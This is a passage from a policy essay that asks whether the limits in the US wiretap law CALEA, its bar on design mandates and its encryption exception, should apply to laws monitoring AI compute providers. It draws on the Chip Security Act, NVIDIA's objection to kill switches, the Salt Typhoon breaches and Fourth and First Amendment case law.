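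Rented computing needs no such function. As Heim and Egan point out, a cloud provider can restrict or cut off a customer's access at any time. A law could require providers to be able to stop a customer's job within an hour of a court order, and most could probably comply using their existing controls.

Limits on use would go further by restricting what a working chip can run. Gloria Z considers a chip that could answer queries only with particular models, because its maker had fused their weights into the metal. Such a chip is possible in theory, but it would need special manufacturing and wouldn't suit AI companies, because they replace their models too often. Heim and Egan described more flexible limits built into chips as a subject of continuing research.

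A rule that exported chips must be unable to train large models would specify a result and let the chipmaker choose how to achieve it, but it would also remove a feature that customers want. So under the second half of a CALEA-style bar, an agency could not impose the rule on its own authority.

| Proposal | Result or method? | Who chooses the method? | Could an agency impose it under a CALEA-style bar? |
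|---|---|---|---|
| Verification under the Chip Security Act | Result, with a list of methods | Commerce | Yes, if exporters can choose the mechanism |
| Signal-based location checks on every exported chip | Method, in outline | The agency picks the technique and the chipmaker writes the software | Doubtful |
| Remote disabling | Either, depending on the wording | The agency if it specifies a switch, otherwise the chipmaker | Only if Congress had enacted it as a capability duty, and not with a specified switch |
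| Limits on what a chip can run | Either, depending on the wording | The agency if it specifies the lock, otherwise the chipmaker | No, because they prohibit a feature |

### NVIDIA's objection and the sponsors' answer

Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA executives over possible tracking functions in a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. After the summons, in August 2025, NVIDIA wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. It called a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and cited the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access fails.

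The company had a commercial reason to say this, because Chinese customers were unlikely to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Its objection was also narrow, covering controls fixed in hardware and functions that work without the owner's knowledge. It defended optional software that the user controls. Its new requirement for foreign cloud companies does not fit that description very well, because a program that customers must run is not optional. But customers know about the program, so the requirement does not contradict the company's objection to hidden switches.

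The bill's sponsors responded mainly by stressing consultation and the need to stop smuggling. On the House Foreign Affairs Committee's page, Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's "technical assistance and industry feedback". John Moolenaar, another sponsor, said location verification would help deny computing power to America's adversaries.

The bill's text addresses NVIDIA's objection more directly. In addition to the clause on kill switches, the bill includes language that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. Location software that customers know about would comply with the bill and resolve most of NVIDIA's objection. The remaining disagreement is over what Commerce might require later, which the clause's weak wording leaves open.

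### Whether the bar should restrain the regulator

CALEA's bar restrains agencies, so it would not stop Congress from passing the second wording at the start of this section, which requires a specified module in every server. A compute law could not stop a later Congress either, because one Congress cannot bind the next, but it could restrain the regulator as well as investigators.

CALEA divided the work among the FBI, the industry, the FCC and the courts. The Chip Security Act would give most of these jobs to the Commerce Department, which would choose the mechanisms, enforce the rules and have the power to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. If Congress copied CALEA's phrase "law enforcement agency or officer" into a compute law, it would be unclear whether the bar covered Commerce, because the department investigates export crimes but also issues licences and writes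 rules.

Courts would also be less able to check Commerce than they were to check the FCC. The June text applies a section of the export-control statute that exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A chipmaker that thought Commerce had prescribed a needlessly intrusive design would struggle to get a judge to consider its objection.

A complete ban on design rules would leave only Congress able to correct an industry standard that missed most hidden training runs. CALEA, by contrast, let the FCC add what the telephone industry's standard had left out.

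But the regulator may also lack the staff to design the system well. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that Commerce would need the equivalent of 10 more employees to write the rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. A team of that size could publish criteria and review audits, but it would struggle to write secure software for every type of accelerator and keep it up to date.

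The better course is probably to let the regulator set a design only as a last resort:

> No agency may require a specific design unless it first finds, on a published record that a court may review, that the designs available to providers do not achieve the result this Act requires.

A bar on specified designs would be stricter than CALEA, which lets the FCC write technical standards whenever the industry's are missing or deficient. The stricter rule makes sense if the regulator also receives the reports, because without the bar it could design the system to collect whatever it wanted.

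### Whether trustworthy reports need a common design

The best argument against copying the bar is that a wiretap is easier to check than a report. Once a carrier connects a tap, investigators can hear the suspect's calls and notice at once if the sound is garbled. A wiretap can still fail silently, which is why the FBI wanted a tone to confirm that the line was working, but agents can test the line by calling the suspect's number.

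A report on computing gives no such sign. If a provider reports that it hosted no training runs above 10^26 operations, the report looks the same whether there were none or its system missed one. When the workload is confidential, the government cannot inspect it to check, so it has to trust the mechanism that produced the report, including the program that counted the operations and the chip that ran it.

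If 20 providers each build their own mechanism, the government has to examine all 20 and keep up with every change. With a single public design, experts everywhere could look for flaws in the same code, and the government could compare one provider's figures with another's. Gloria Z's account of confidential AI services supports part of this argument, since it holds that for users to trust a service, everything that runs in it should come from material the public can audit. Secret, constantly changing software from many companies would be a poor basis for that trust.

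But the government can check a mechanism without having designed it. It could publish criteria, have independent auditors apply them, and run its own tests. For example, it could rent machines under another name, train a model and see whether the provider reported the run. A full run of 10^26 operations would cost far too much, but the law could let the regulator set a secret, much lower threshold for tests. At the accelerator speed assumed earlier, 100 chips would perform 10^22 operations in about 70 hours.

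Repeated tests would let the government estimate how reliable a provider's system is. If the system missed 5 percent of such jobs, the chance of it catching 59 in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. A system that passed all 59 tests would therefore probably miss fewer than one job in 20. But this holds only for jobs like those tested. A developer trying to hide a run would disguise it, and disguises have sharply reduced the accuracy of some detection methods. The regulator would need to test with disguised jobs and keep inventing new disguises.

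The timing of the regulator's checks also matters. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the Chip Security Act lists "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. A company that knew when the auditors were coming could move incriminating equipment first. A design bar would not stop the regulator from fixing this, because the timing of an inspection is part of the government's own methods, not the provider's equipment.

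The bar also would not stop companies from voluntarily adopting a common design. CALEA encouraged this by treating any carrier that followed an accepted industry standard as compliant. A compute law could do the same for providers that use an open reporting program. They would need little further scrutiny, while a provider that preferred its own program would have to pay for a separate audit. Most would probably choose the common program to save money. Gloria Z found that the private AI services already on the market follow a consistent pattern, although no government prescribed one.

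Tests and audits should therefore be enough for reports based on billing records and power meters, because an auditor can compare those reports with invoices, electricity bills and the number of machines in the building. Tests and audits are less convincing for statements that come from inside a confidential workload, because there may be no independent record to check them against. For these statements, the law should make inspection of the reporting program part of the required result. It could accept any program whose source code is public and whose finished version an independent auditor can reproduce. This would rule out secret programs but leave companies free to write their own.

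Outsiders can hardly check the chip itself. A common design would help if the government could also follow it through manufacture. But if the government ordered a monitoring module, tenants could hardly check it either, and would have to trust that it did not copy their data. Most confidential AI work already depends on hardware from a few companies, so the government would have only a few designs to examine even without prescribing one. It would need those companies to open their designs and factories to inspectors, and a law could require that access without specifying what they build.

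## Whether the reasons for CALEA's limits hold for compute

Congress wrote CALEA's two limits with the telephone industry of 1994 in mind. The case for copying them into a law on AI compute rests on four premises:

1. When a company builds access for the government, it also creates an opening for intruders.
2. The Constitution restricts the government's power to make a company search or decrypt its customers' data.
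3. Compute providers resemble telephone carriers closely enough for the same rules to suit both.
4. The harm from workloads that the government cannot read is small enough to tolerate.

A reason for CALEA's limits can hold for compute but support only one of them, so Congress might be justified in copying the encryption exception but not the design bar, or the reverse.

### Premise 1: Built-in access endangers everyone

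The most prominent evidence comes from Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into at least nine large American telephone and broadband companies, including AT&T and Verizon. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers also copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests.

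Wiretap orders are especially useful to a foreign government because, as Landau (2024) points out in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*, they show which of that government's agents the United States has discovered and, by omission, which are still safe.

How the hackers reached the wiretap systems is less clear. EPIC, a privacy group, says the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA made carriers create. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports a more cautious account from a senior FBI official, who said in December 2024 that the hackers had entered the wiretap systems but had not necessarily started there in every case. At two of the victims, the official said, they had explored other parts of the network first. Landau, a professor of cybersecurity, thinks the breach "almost certainly" resulted from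 CALEA, but acknowledges that no technical details are public.

The public evidence therefore shows that the hackers targeted the wiretap systems, but it doesn't show that they got in through them. Without CALEA, the hackers could probably still have taken call records, which carriers keep for billing. But Landau gives several reasons why the Act may have made the wiretap information easier to steal. Carriers may now send intercepted calls to the police over the internet instead of leased lines. Automation has removed many of the people an intruder would once have had to deceive. Carriers store wiretap orders more centrally, and many rely on outside companies to deliver the results. Landau suspects that the hackers could have first got in through one of those companies.

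An earlier case in Greece is better evidence that intruders can use the wiretapping access itself. Intruders put rogue software on a telephone switch and used its wiretapping interface to listen to 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for 10 months. The interface followed a European specification modelled on CALEA's requirements. Landau also reports that, in a 2011 conversation, a former technical director at the National Security Agency said the agency had tested CALEA-compliant switches from several large manufacturers and found security problems in every one.

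Defenders of built-in access can answer that the fault lies with careless security. Salt Typhoon exploited flaws that were already publicly known, according to the FCC. Gallagher describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" across American telephone networks. CISA withheld it for four years. If the networks were that weak, skilled spies would have got in even without CALEA, and the remedy would be to protect the access better rather than abolish it.

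Blaze, who found the weakness in the Clipper chip, doubts that carriers can protect the wiretap access CALEA requires without major changes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Blaze told a House committee something like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable". Schneier (2025), in *Arguing Against CALEA*, quotes more of the testimony, in which Blaze says CALEA's requirements have changed little in three decades while the networks they apply to have changed radically, giving attackers many more ways in.

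### The FCC's ruling on network security and its reversal

In January 2025 the FCC tried to make carriers protect their networks better. It relied on section 105 of the Act (section 1004 in the U.S. Code), which requires carriers to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" is lawfully authorised and involves an employee. The FCC ruled that this obliges carriers to secure their networks against everyone, including foreign hackers. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) explains that the duty covered how carriers manage their networks as well as the equipment they choose. The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to meet the duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

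The FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling ten months later, in November 2025, after a change of administration. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that section 105 covers only a carrier's switching premises, not its whole network, and that "interception" means capturing communications as they happen, not stealing stored data. The FCC also concluded that it could not enforce its reading of CALEA without first adopting rules. It preferred voluntary measures because carriers had agreed to fix known flaws faster and share more information about threats.

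Three trade associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), calling the earlier ruling "prescriptive and counterproductive". Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, objected that Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives companies have to fix the weaknesses that let the hackers in. Three weeks later Senator Mark Warner told reporters that intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether the hackers had gone, and he believed they had not, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). In September 2026 Warner and Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill on telephone network security whose standards would be voluntary, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt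 Typhoon hacks*.

Carriers must still build law enforcement access into their networks, but on the FCC's current reading, section 105 does not require them to secure the rest of the network, through which intruders can reach that access. A compute law could avoid this gap by attaching an explicit security duty to any access it requires. If the law also barred the regulator from requiring specific designs, Congress would have to word that duty carefully, because an order to use a particular login system might count as a specific design. Congress could instead require a result, such as withstanding an independent attempt to break in.

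### What an attacker would gain from AI workloads

Access to AI workloads could be worth far more to an attacker than access to telephone calls, mainly because it might expose a model's weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to help prevent the theft of weights, algorithms and training data, as well as keep records for the government.

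How much an attacker could take would depend on the duty. Usage reports would reveal which companies were training large models and roughly how far along they were. Rivals would like to know this, but could not build a model from it. Stored copies of tenants' keys could give an attacker the models themselves. A built-in means of control creates a different danger, because an intruder who took it over could do harm by shutting a system down, without reading or stealing anything. In the opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) argues that mandatory kill switches for AI agents would threaten critical infrastructure.

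Hackers can also target the government's own files. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps. It later classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) attributes the breach to hackers linked to China. A government database of large AI workloads would need strong protection even if it contained only usage reports, and neither of CALEA's limits would protect it.

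The first premise strongly supports the encryption exception, because nobody can steal keys from a provider that does not have them. EPIC notes that after Salt Typhoon, the FBI took the unprecedented step of recommending end-to-end encrypted messages over ordinary texts, which intruders inside a carrier's network can read.

Support for the design bar is more mixed. The premise is a good reason to stop an agency from forbidding a protective feature such as confidential computing, but a weaker reason to stop it from specifying equipment, because industry has also produced insecure designs. Manufacturers designed the switches that failed the National Security Agency's tests. The industry's own wiretap standard, Landau adds, required no authentication for access to the channels carrying intercepted calls and signalling data. A government-chosen design could be worse, since every provider would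 share its flaws, but the danger comes mainly from the access itself.

### Premise 2: The Constitution limits forced access

In analyzing compute monitoring, Lu distinguishes among reporting how much computing a tenant uses, inspecting the tenant's data, and writing tools to decrypt that data. The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable government searches, mainly protects tenants. Providers may have their own objection under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and also limits the government's power to compel speech.

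Usage reports are probably lawful under both the First and Fourth Amendments. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. Lu reasons that the same rule probably covers compute purchases and usage logs. For the First Amendment, Lu applies a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), under which the government can require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. A requirement to report a name or a chip count would easily pass this test.

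A requirement that providers give the government their opinion of what a model might do is less likely to survive a court challenge, because courts might examine it more strictly. The Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in 2024, which would have made providers decide whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

Forced inspection is harder to defend. A private company can ordinarily look through its customers' files without violating the Fourth Amendment, unless it is acting as a government agent. Courts have developed this distinction largely in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned a customer's files, because no statute compelled the scan.

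Lu applies the same reasoning to compute. A provider that reports what it already knows probably remains a private party. The large cloud companies are not publicly known to search tenants' training data now. If a statute required a provider to do so, a court could well find that it was searching on the government's behalf.

Automated searches raise another difficulty because a provider's software might flag a job as suspicious without any employee looking at it. An official who then opened the tenant's files might see more than the provider had, and so conduct a new search that needs a warrant. Two federal appeals courts have taken this view of automatically flagged images, while two others have allowed officials to open them without a warrant.

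The tenant must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in its data. Lu thinks encryption helps to establish one because it resembles locking a briefcase. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create such an expectation. He compared it to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the police from deciphering. Lu cites two replies. The first is that nobody can work out a modern key from skill or general knowledge, which is how a translator understands a foreign text. The second is that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital data since 2001, requiring warrants to search the phones of people under arrest and taking into account how much a phone's location records reveal.

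No court has settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud. Even if Kerr is right, his argument is limited, and would help the government most if it already lawfully held the encrypted files and wanted to decode them. A tenant that rents private storage may have an expectation of privacy for reasons other than encryption, just as the owner of an unlocked briefcase still has some protection.

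A tenant could also consent to inspection. Courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service is enough. Some have held that customers gave up their privacy by accepting terms that let the company examine their files. Others have found that customers kept it, particularly where the terms did not clearly warn them. Kerr thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent. Consent is less doubtful for the largest AI tenants, which negotiate their contracts and presumably know the terms. But if a law required every provider to insist on the same clause, a tenant could argue that it had no real choice.

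**Forced decryption tools** are the most contested issue. Lu argues that an order to write one is probably compelled speech. Courts began treating computer code as speech in the late 1990s, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If an order counts as compelling a particular message, the government must show that the order is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a back door affecting every customer would fail this test, since few customers are building dangerous models and those who are could add their own encryption.

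But many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and give First Amendment protection only to the first kind. Several scholars conclude that an order to build a back door into purely functional encryption software therefore raises no First Amendment issue. Lu replies that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, so an order to break it would force the provider to contradict itself.

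This reply is too broad, because almost any company can describe a product feature as an expression of its values. A carrier that had promised its customers privacy could use the same argument against CALEA's duty to make calls tappable. A compute law could also be much narrower than the one Lu has in mind. If it applied only to workloads above 10^26 operations and required a court order each time, the government could better answer the charge that the law swept in ordinary customers. If the government wrote the software itself and ordered the provider to install it, the provider would have a weaker claim that the law was making it speak, although tenants could still object to the search.

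A more general reason not to rely too heavily on this premise is that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches without forbidding them, so a valid warrant would usually overcome a tenant's objection. The constitutional limits would also apply whether or not Congress copied CALEA, so an encryption exception would mainly save providers from having to win an uncertain case about compelled speech.

The second premise therefore supports the encryption exception in part, but gives very little support to the bar on design mandates. An order to install a particular power meter is unlikely to be a search of the tenant's data or to compel speech from the provider. A government-specified program that reads tenants' files would raise constitutional problems because of what it reads, not because the government chose its design.

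### Premise 3: Compute providers resemble carriers

A carrier transmits a message that someone else wrote, whereas a compute provider does the customer's computing, including every multiplication in a training run. The provider arguably bears more responsibility for the result, but running a computation does not reveal its purpose, especially if the job is confidential. The provider's role is a better argument for requiring it to turn away suspicious customers than for requiring it to decrypt their work.

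Wiretaps and oversight of training also differ in whom they cover. Police need a court order for each tap, whereas a reporting law would apply to every large tenant all the time, whether or not anyone suspected wrongdoing. Heim and colleagues compare the compute provider's role to that of airlines and banks, which verify their customers' identities and keep records on them. Banks also try to stop illicit payments.

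These comparisons support standing duties to check names and record usage, but not standing access to everything a tenant is working on. CALEA's limits matter more when monitoring is permanent, because an agency that chose the design would control a system that monitored every large tenant, rather than one it could use only against named suspects.

Compute oversight would also affect fewer people. A carrier may have millions of subscribers, while very few companies train frontier models. Heim and colleagues consider this an advantage because a law could apply only to those companies. A company, even one with valuable trade secrets, also has a weaker claim to privacy than a person making a telephone call, so a right to keep a training run completely secret is harder to justify.

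However, this reasoning applies only to training. When a tenant uses a trained model to run a chatbot, its workload may contain conversations with millions of people. An order to decrypt that workload could expose the medical questions, legal problems and business plans of users nobody suspects of wrongdoing. A single corporate tenant running inference can therefore affect the public's privacy as much as a telephone company does.

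Compute providers may also have a stake in what their customers do, whereas a telephone company seldom has any interest in the content of its customers' calls. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that some leading AI developers have close partnerships with cloud companies, such as OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already looking into such relationships.

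These ties strengthen the case for the encryption exception, because Google develops its own models and a rule that made it keep Anthropic's keys would give it the means to read a competitor's work. But they weaken the case for letting providers choose how to report. A cloud company that has invested in a developer could lose money if its own report led the government to halt a training run, so it might prefer a less thorough method. Auditors with no stake in either company could reduce this risk without dictating a design.

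Congress limited CALEA's design mandates in 1994 partly because it did not want to freeze telephone technology. That reason also holds for compute, because AI hardware is changing at least as fast. A monitoring module designed for NVIDIA's first confidential accelerator might not work with its new confidential racks. An agency that specified equipment would have to revise its rules with each generation of hardware or hold back improvements in security.

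Cloud customers can also move more easily than telephone customers. A caller in Ohio needs a network that works in Ohio, but a developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity. Heim and colleagues warn that an oversight scheme would need support from several countries, or AI work would move to places with weaker rules. They add that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. The software industry used a similar argument against the Clipper chip. This argument is stronger against forced decryption than against a report on how many chips a customer rented.

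The two cases are similar enough to support both limits as rules about providers. A ban on government design mandates would also need to come with independent audits, because some providers have a reason to underreport. The premise behind the encryption exception supports leaving the keys with the tenant, but it does not show that a company training one of the world's largest models should be free to tell the government nothing about it.

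### Premise 4: The harm from unseen workloads is tolerable

When Congress passed CALEA, it accepted that the police would not be able to understand some of the calls they intercepted. An unreadable call can conceal a murder or a terrorist attack, but most conceal crimes that involve a limited number of people, and investigators can often find other evidence. A hidden training run could have wider effects. If it produced a model that was good at breaking into computers, its owner could run thousands of copies at once or give the weights to others. Congress might reasonably be more willing to accept a thousand unreadable calls than one unreadable workload of that kind.

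Heim and colleagues also doubt that governments can rely on developers to report on themselves, because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Writing in March 2024, they found no practical methods for catching violations, such as random spot checks, in either the American executive order then in force or the European Union's proposed AI Act. If developers might hide a dangerous result and nobody could check, it would be complacent to call the resulting harm tolerable.

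The size of the harm does not by itself justify forced decryption, though, because a theft could cause the same harm. Let *H* be the harm if a dangerous model ends up in the wrong hands. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that reading encrypted workloads prevents this, and *q* the chance that the access causes it, for example because a spy steals the stored keys. Access then prevents an expected harm of *p* × *H* and adds one of *q* × *H*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *q*, however large *H* is.

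Some invented numbers show how small the margin could be. Take the earlier example of five large encrypted workloads in a year. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being secretly dangerous, and reading it gave the government a 20 percent chance of stopping it in time, *p* would be:

5 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.001

Keeping copies of the keys would then do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of a disastrous theft by more than one in a thousand. After Salt Typhoon and the breach at the FBI, it is hard to be confident that the increase would be smaller than that.

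The calculation assumes that both routes lead to equal harm, which may be wrong. A developer that hides a dangerous model may be more likely to use it for an attack than a spy who steals one for a national laboratory. The calculation also applies only to access that could expose a model's weights. Usage reports and limited disclosure of training data would add much less risk of theft, so the argument from the size of the harm is stronger for them than for stored keys.

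Congress could also regulate developers directly. A developer has its own keys and knows what it is trying to build, so the government could require it to test its models, keep records and admit inspectors without asking the provider to decrypt anything. Heim and colleagues present providers' duties as a supplement to rules for developers. Usage reports could identify a large developer that had not come forward, and the rules for developers would then determine what it had to disclose.

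This works best for companies that have offices, staff and a reputation to lose. Investigators would need a way to get information about shell companies and dishonest developers without their cooperation.

With legal authority, the police could exploit existing flaws in a suspect's equipment, a method called lawful hacking. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had been sceptical of it, said on a Lawfare podcast that it had turned out to be more robust than expected. Rozenshtein called the breach of CALEA's systems a vivid reminder of the worst case. Investigators could use lawful hacking on a tenant's office computers, where the keys may be easier to reach than the inside of a protected chip. It would not always work, and a government that keeps a flaw secret for its own use leaves other people exposed to it. But it targets one suspect and does not require every provider to weaken its service.

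Forcing providers to decrypt workloads would also miss some of the harm. Lu points out that an attacker can make a small malicious change to an existing model, which measurements of compute would not detect. The government would then have no reason to seek an order to decrypt that workload.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If the government knew only what providers reported, it would be hard to call the remaining harm tolerable, and the premise would not support the encryption exception. It supports the exception only if Congress also regulates developers and can enforce those rules against developers that do not cooperate. The premise has little bearing on the design bar. A grave danger justifies demanding more reliable results from providers, but it is a reason for the government to choose the method only if the providers' own methods fail.
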